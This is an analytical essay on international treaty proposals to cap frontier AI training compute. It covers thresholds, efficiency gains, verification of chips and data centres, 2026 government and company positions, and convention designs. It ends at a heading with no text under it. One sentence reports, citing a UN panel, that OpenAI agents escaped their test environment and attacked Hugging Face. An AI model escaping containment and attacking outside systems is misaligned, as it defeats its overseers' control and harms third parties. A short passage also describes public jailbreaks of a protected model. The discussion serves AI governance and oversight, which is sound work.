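*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give figures, and the other four deal mainly with verification. The four with figures are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and one by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. In the table below, post-training means further training after a model's main training run.

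| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Computing speed prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | – | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 a second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 a second |

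The highest ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 would therefore have allowed every model on Epoch's list, although companies rarely publish these figures and may have gone higher since. A ban at 10^24 would have caught 50 to 100 models that already existed in mid-2025, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a MIRI text that uses the same thresholds as Scher and colleagues.

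*A Narrow Path* would constrain today's developers mainly through its speed limit. Applied to a whole cluster, a limit of 10^19 FLOP a second would allow about 10,000 H100s, which would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Proposed ceilings have also risen as frontier AI has advanced. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with a ban at 10^24 FLOP. He expected the figure to fall as algorithms improved, but his later plan with colleagues set it a thousand times higher.

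The same figure can represent different amounts of computation, depending on how operations are counted. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations. The MIRI text counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to simpler arithmetic.

EU law already has a threshold that triggers duties rather than a ban. The AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Developers can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, without a new law, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. The Montreal Protocol's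 adjustment clause gives its parties a similar power.

### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP permits a model that would have needed *C* × *a*^*t* FLOP at the start. This figure is the effective compute. With *a* = 3, a fixed cap permits about 16 times as much effective compute after 30 months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

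Nobody knows the yearly gain precisely. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four earlier measurements into a central rate of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds gains from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable.

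| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Gain under a fixed cap after 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Tadepalli, low end | 3 times |
| 2.5 times | Tadepalli, central | 10 times |
| 3 times | Round figure | 16 times |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 88 times |
| 10 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 320 times |
| 60 times | Highest estimate that Barnett cites | 28,000 times |

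Tadepalli's central rate only partly measures training efficiency. He wanted to know how cheaply AI could do research, so he gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models. Another of his sources, more relevant to a training cap, found that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.7 times a year, or 12 times in 30 months, so the round figure of 3 times a year is reasonable, if slightly high.

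Past gains were also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to a single switch from older network designs to the transformer, which current language models use. The gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. At about 10^16 FLOP they may have been as little as 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for a decade of progress overall. A low cap might therefore weaken more slowly than the average gains imply, though every proposed cap is far above 10^16 FLOP. It could also remain effective for years and then lose most of its effect after one discovery.

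Frontier AI also advances while governments negotiate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold). At that rate, compute grows about 56-fold in 30 months, with a range of 32-fold to 88-fold. Production of the two main CFCs was growing by about 7% a year before the Vienna Convention, or 18% over 30 months.

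Growth in training compute could slow soon. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown 1.4 times a year and should reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of five, or 24 times in 30 months. Leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, and at that rate training compute would rise about tenfold in 30 months.

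Delay is therefore a bigger problem for AI than it was for ozone. If governments signed a framework convention today and 30 months later capped training runs at the size of today's largest, companies would have to cut their largest runs by about 98%. A government unwilling to require this could propose a higher cap, but that would permit models far stronger than those that prompted the talks. The treaties compared earlier had a median wait of 92 months, over which fivefold annual growth would make the largest training runs about 230,000 times larger. Chip production could hardly support that, so it is not a forecast, but any number that negotiators provisionally chose at the start would no longer be meaningful.

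### Keeping the number current

If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds each year to hold effective compute steady. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP after 30 months. Under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, an adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to legal effect, so each cut would lag behind efficiency gains by about a year.

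Some AI proposals would allow faster revision. Miotti provides for a review at least once a year, and two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite recommend one every couple of months. The MIRI text lets the head of a new agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a majority of a 15-member council approves it. Governments that hesitated over Montreal's adjustment clause would probably find this power much harder to accept.

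In practice, the cap can also be lowered only so far. The MIRI text leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, and 16 H100s can complete a run of about that size in a week or so. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, such a run could match a 10^24 FLOP run today after a little more than four years, or after five years at Tadepalli's central rate. After that, someone could train a model as strong as those the text now bans on 16 H100s that nobody inspects.

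For this reason the MIRI text also restricts research into more efficient methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such restriction. Compliance would be very hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the methods used on monitored clusters, but accepts that researchers could develop and use new ones in small secret data centres.

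### Post-training and inference

A limit on the main training run also misses much of what makes a model capable. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected material, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a finished model. Each of these methods can produce a strong model with new training that stays below the limit.

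Inference, the running of a trained model, offers another way around the limit. A model that works longer on a problem often does better, with no extra training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training cuts the compute needed to run a model to about a tenth. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a company held to a tenth of the training compute could make up for it by using 3 to 10 times more compute on each answer.

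Negotiators could count post-training towards the limit, as the MIRI text does. That text also sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Many of these models are free to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could forbid major upgrades.

Limiting inference is harder because paying customers use AI through inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. Very long or heavy use might still need a large data centre, which inspectors could already be monitoring.

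### Why capability tests do not settle it

A capability threshold would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold. Governments fear a model that can attack power grids or help to make a pathogen, however much compute went into it. The MIRI text states a preference for capability limits, but explains that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A developer can estimate compute in advance, whereas a breach of a capability limit may become known only once the model exists. Barnett thinks it may then be impossible to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

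The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Righetti, a researcher who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions differs from helping a novice to build a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial in which some non-experts have help from the model and others do not.

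Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a case in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

States would disagree about method, and a government might also not want foreign inspectors to learn how well its best model attacks computer networks. The skills that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. Compute is a poorer measure of danger, but rival governments can at least agree on how to add it up.

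A limit can combine compute thresholds with audits or tests. Scholefield and colleagues favour using a compute threshold to decide which models need close scrutiny, then audits to decide whether development may continue. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests to update the compute threshold, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's scores with less compute. This resembles weighting ozone-depleting chemicals by the damage each does per tonne, with test scores used to set the weight. But chemists could measure that damage, whereas estimates of AI efficiency still differ by a factor of ten or more.

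### What inspectors could confirm today

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three parts. Inspectors must stop anyone from using declared chips to break the rules, make sure new chips go to declared sites, and find chips that are already hidden.

New chips are probably the easiest to count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre.

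The surest check on declared chips is to cut their power and confirm that it stays off, but the owner then loses all use of them. Checking what a running cluster computes is still largely a research problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded, time-stamped summary of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method cannot detect an undeclared data centre.

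Hidden chips are the hardest part, and the difficulty depends on the threshold. The table shows how many H100s running at full speed could reach each proposed ceiling in 100 days. Real training uses only part of a chip's speed, so it would need two or three times as many.

| Ceiling | H100s needed for 100 days | How visible a site of about that size is |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 120 | Fits in a shipping container, with no distinctive cooling |
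| 10^25 FLOP | 1,200 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,000 | Satellites can usually find it |
| 10^27 FLOP | 120,000 | Difficult to conceal |

Satellites can usually find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because sites that large need unusually large cooling plants. This figure comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The figure assumes that owners are not hiding their sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

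Purchase records are useful but incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other, and either country could refuse to open its military sites.

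A low ceiling gives more protection against better algorithms, but satellites cannot detect violations of it. Governments could probably detect most violations of a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP today. Enforcing a ban above 10^24 would depend almost entirely on accurate chip records, informants and inspectors.

### When to relax a cap

A government may also refuse a cap for fear that it will never end. Finke examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it had achieved its purpose. He then graded seven possible ways to relax a compute cap. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition tracks whether the risk has fallen. The table leaves out his fourth and least important criterion, precedent.

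| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Respect for sovereignty | Ease of verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
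| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Progress in safety scores highest on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, but he finds no agreed way to define how much progress is enough. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but it provides little information about stronger models, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately.

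He recommends a five-year agreement with the cap in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave at four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is short because members might need to respond to an outsider, and companies have built a frontier data centre in about four months.

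Finke compares this with the Vienna Convention but reverses the order, so states would accept the limit first and negotiate later over when to loosen it. They would not have to wait for a first number. The proposal is weakest when the five years end, because an extension needs agreement and a state that wants the cap gone can withhold it. A default that only a vote could remove, like Montreal's 50% cut, would take away that state's advantage, but might put off states that want a guaranteed way out.

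Finke also notes that a compute cap would not stop AI progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving. Over five years, efficiency gains of 2.5 to 3 times a year would multiply the effective compute under a fixed cap by roughly 100 to 240. Unless the parties lowered the cap regularly, it would be much less restrictive by the time they met to discuss relaxing it.

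## Government and company positions on AI limits in 2026

In autumn 2026, many governments called for international rules on frontier AI, and some AI companies called for slower development. None of the main calls included a numerical limit. The United States opposed any system of global control, while China supported rules made through the UN but did not propose a cap.

AI quickly became a main subject of diplomacy. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements at the UN's General Debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

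### Four calls for international rules

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. These limits concern how AI behaves rather than how powerful it may become. He said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

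Singapore has not made a formal proposal. Balakrishnan told reporters after the speech that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He suggested that governments could start with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and fast cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework in his UN speech.

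Five days before Balakrishnan's speech, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It was backed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the European Commission (Hindustan Times, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to agree on common standards and share incident reports. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

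Under this plan, a model that crossed a capability threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a ban. That could still help with deferred limits, because a test result would lead governments to meet even if some preferred not to. But the leaders did not define any thresholds, and governments would first have to agree on the tests. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

France organised its own initiative on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's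 prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be a leading subject of his country's G20 presidency in 2027.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the most ambitious date. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, he urged states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times. Such a framework need not be a treaty. If he meant one, states would have about 13 months to finish it, and they have not yet launched talks. The climate convention took 17 months from the launch of talks to a final text. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to lead the effort.

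### Why Washington refuses and what Beijing supports

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, according to The Irish Times. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. But he added that AI has some negative aspects that need great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

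After Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." The leader in the two-power game refuses an equal ceiling for the same reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports the same policy on security grounds, saying the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

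The United States opposed even a UN scientific panel on AI that assesses evidence and makes no rules. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

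Trump has about two years left in office, and a later president could take a different view. But a treaty would normally still need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered Kratsios at the same Security Council meeting by calling for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes this as a call for restrictions, but in the passage The Irish Times quotes, Fu speaks of coordinating development strategies, governance and technical standards, and does not mention a ceiling. A consensus-based framework would also let China block any limit it opposed.

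Balakrishnan thinks China blames a century of suffering on missing the industrial revolution and will not let anyone hold it back this time. He admitted that he was projecting motives onto another government. If he is right, China would refuse a freeze that kept it behind the United States, however strongly it supports UN rules in general. China also risks little by supporting such rules for now, because American opposition means it is unlikely to have to vote on an actual cap.

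### The US–China dialogue

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the next round would follow in November (*Urgent*, 2026).

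Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

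The military understanding comes closer to a substantive rule than anything else in the talks, but it is only a political statement. Its details come from only one side, and it does not define "major". In the same month, the United States helped block a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

The officials' dialogue is separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the next round, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming.

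Its expected agenda does not include a limit. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, named three likely subjects: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

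The agenda could still help with a later numerical limit, because agreeing on definitions is the first step from incident reports to a number. The two sides have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the hotline.

### The vote on Russia's resolution

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft's title refers to supporting the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Assembly created alongside the panel. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

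The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. Russian reports such as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) give 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the number of participating states to 183, and two other votes reported from the same meeting had 183 and 184. Abstentions do not count toward the result, so the draft would have passed either way.

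The draft received 79 votes in favour and 57 against, but some of the states that voted no support international control of AI. Norway, which had launched the call for an institution two months earlier, voted no. So did Canada and Australia, whose prime ministers had signed that call, and Canada described their objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had begun. The United States objected instead that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

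Supporters of Russia's UN resolution on AI regulation also had various aims. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Russian diplomats presented the draft as a way to widen poorer countries' access to AI and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it. States that want access to AI do not necessarily want to cap it. Mexico also voted for the resolution but asked other states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

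In February, America's European and Asian allies, Russia and China all voted for the panel. Nine months later they divided over a draft meant to support it, which also suggests that many of them objected to the draft or its sponsor rather than to the UN having a role. The later vote does show that Western governments and much of the developing world disagree about who should lead the process. It gives almost no indication of how many states would accept a limit, because the draft did not contain one.

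### What the companies want

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for international cooperation at the UN in September. Amodei said Anthropic would slow development, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first of these and that Altman promised to match it.

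The companies have a reason to ask governments for help. Reddy argues that slowing down alone may give a company's competitors an advantage, and several of the companies need high valuations because they are preparing to sell shares to the public. DuPont also preferred a rule that bound its competitors, but it expected to sell replacements for CFCs. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable product to sell in place of more capable models. "Pacing" is also not yet a quantity that a treaty could set. A slowdown might benefit companies that are already ahead, which gives their rivals a reason to distrust the idea.

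The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead with AI development, according to The Brussels Times. Nvidia sells the chips that a compute cap would restrict. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry does not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

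On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Companies that disagree about slowing down could all sign it, probably because it requires neither a slowdown nor a ceiling. It may make auditing more common, but it also lets the US government say it has acted, without passing a law or joining a treaty.

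### Which conditions for a limit are present

Judging by the six factors that helped explain earlier treaties, the outlook for a binding cap is poor. The factors appear below in the order of importance suggested by those treaties.

| Condition | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| National benefit for the largest producers | Disputed, and the US government sees a net loss |
| Available substitutes | Mostly absent |
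| Penalties for outsiders | Absent, although the tools exist |
| Payments to reluctant states | Absent |
| Agreed science | Disputed |
| Few producers | Present |

The only condition clearly met is that there are few producers, since the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power. This condition mattered least in earlier treaties.

The UN panel assesses the science but does not yet have enough authority. It has described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments can agree that this happened and still disagree about how dangerous a stronger model would be. The US government also has less reason to trust the panel, which it voted against, than it had to trust the 1986 ozone assessment, which NASA coordinated.

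Poorer countries have shown they want support. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take part fully in the next Global Dialogue, and Cuba asked for a meaningful role in creating and using AI. A fund or shared computing power might bring such states into a treaty, as the ozone fund brought in China and India, but it would not address the American objection.

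On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. These controls resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on outsiders, which a country could escape by joining the treaty. But China cannot remove the chip controls by accepting an AI limit, because their purpose is to protect the American lead. The controls may also be becoming less effective, since Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it develops its own.

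Restricting access to a model comes closest to substituting for a limit, and it costs the developer less than giving up the model because approved users still pay for it. Reddy points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restrict access to powerful cyber tools, and to talks between Chinese officials and industry about restricting foreign access to advanced models. Freely downloadable models weaken this approach because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them.

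Domestic rules are better evidence of national benefit than speeches are. No US federal law caps the compute or capability of a model. California's proposal to let the state cap recursive self-improvement comes closest, but it is not yet law. Testing and incident reporting have much more support, since state and EU laws already cover part of this and several leading developers accepted evaluations in the Paris call. An international agreement on testing and reporting would therefore require much that American companies already do or have promised, whereas no major AI power has yet imposed a cap on itself.

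## Designs for AI: convention first or numbers first

Negotiators on frontier AI could sign a convention now and set a numerical cap later, or wait for a treaty that includes a cap. Researchers have proposed both kinds of treaty, and some that mix them. The largest AI states do not currently want a cap, so a numbers-first treaty would have to wait until they change their minds. A convention could start sooner but might never lead to a cap.

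### Why start without numbers

One argument for starting with a convention is that governments could study AI before writing detailed rules. Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators do not know what harm a young technology will do until it has become hard to control. A rushed agreement might also fix numerical limits on AI for decades, because states rarely manage to amend treaties with many members.

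Uncertainty is a good argument against setting a number that is hard to change, but an adjustment clause like the Montreal Protocol's would address much of that concern. A few years of reporting might show which unit of measurement works best but not how much compute is dangerous, so uncertainty is a stronger reason to postpone choosing a unit than to postpone every limit.

A vague text can also attract more members. Villalobos and Maas describe how AI law could otherwise split between two treaties. The United States and its allies might write one on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while China and a group of developing countries write another on sharing the benefits of AI and controlling its risks. A single convention could include both groups and leave the details to protocols.

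Members would then have a standing forum. The legal scholar Timothy Meyer, whom Villalobos and Maas quote, argues that a permanent conference makes it harder for states to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue. This would help countries without frontier developers, which might otherwise have to accept whatever the United States and China agreed. The two powers may prefer to negotiate only with each other for the same reason.

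A general duty sets a minimum but no maximum, so ambitious governments can pass stricter laws at home. Villalobos and Maas concede that other governments may do only the minimum and put off more urgent measures.

### The objections and the replies

Lawrence Susskind, who studies negotiation at MIT, argued in *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994) that the two-step method is slow and encourages agreements that demand no more than the least willing government will accept. Negotiators want many signatures on the convention, so they weaken the text until reluctant states can sign. Those states then have seats at the conference of the parties, where they can weaken the protocol as well.

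The earlier treaties support the criticism that framework treaties are slow, since the deferred rules that states did adopt took a median of nearly eight years. But the method may not be the cause of the delay. Villalobos and Maas report Matz-Lück's view that states turn to a framework when negotiations have already stalled. If she is right, critics should compare a framework with no treaty at all, because states could not have agreed on a protocol quickly.

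That reply does not address Susskind's second charge, which has more to do with voting rules. Under consensus, the least willing state can keep the limits weak in a numbers-first treaty as easily as in a protocol. Allowing the conference to vote reduces this power, though a state can still refuse to ratify.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who had warned that high compliance often reflects undemanding treaties, proposed in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a few states that want deep cooperation should start first and admit others later, when those states are willing to accept the existing rules. Suppose three states would accept a 40% cut and two others only 10%. If all five negotiate by consensus, they settle on 10%. If the three start alone, they cut by 40%, and any state that joins later has to match them. The European Union grew in roughly this way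 from six members to 27, and each newcomer had to adopt the laws already in place.

The argument depends on how much of the activity the willing states control. If the five states in the example are the same size, a 40% cut by the three willing states reduces the total by 24%, compared with 10% for the weaker agreement among all five. If the three control only a tenth of the activity, the same cut reduces the total by only 4%. All countries other than the United States and China together control roughly a tenth of AI computing power, so an agreement that includes neither would limit very little.

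Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that wide membership makes an agreement shallow only if every member must accept the same limit. If limits differ by state, as in the 1994 sulphur protocol, reluctant states can join without weakening the limits on others. This approach works less well for AI, because a state that agreed to a lower ceiling than its rival would be accepting a competitive disadvantage.

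An agreement between only the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development, but perhaps only for a time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to start and then bring in nearly all other countries.

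The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for caps, was a numbers-first treaty that bound the largest producers almost at once, which few deferred limits have done. Five naval powers agreed in under three months to cap their battleship fleets, and they scrapped dozens of ships. The treaty allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan came to resent its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

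### The convention that already exists

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets no limit on compute or capability. It requires its parties to protect democratic institutions and adopt transparency rules, such as identifying AI-generated content to users, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They must also assess risks and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Article 16 comes closest to a limit. It requires each party to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to that party alone.

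The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each government must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records three choices. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, the EU will use its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". A government could meet this duty with much weaker rules than the EU's.

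The treaty has exceptions for national security, defence and most research on unreleased systems, so it barely covers military training runs or powerful models that companies keep for their own use.

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

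Leaving out numbers has not made ratification fast. The Montreal Protocol, which imposed binding cuts, had thirty ratifications within sixteen months of its signature, while this convention had one after more than two years. Governments seem to ratify quickly when they see an urgent benefit, and they may expect little benefit from a treaty that requires little of them.

### Four designs for AI

The designs below differ most in what would bind states on the first day.

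| Design | Number from the start? | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Only where states already agree | A list of protocols, possibly with dates |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (CIGI) | No, it describes risk levels in words | Up to nine protocols |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Yes, a threshold for audits | Better tests and standards |
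| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, a ban above a threshold | Technical annexes and terms for lifting the ban |

#### The hybrid convention

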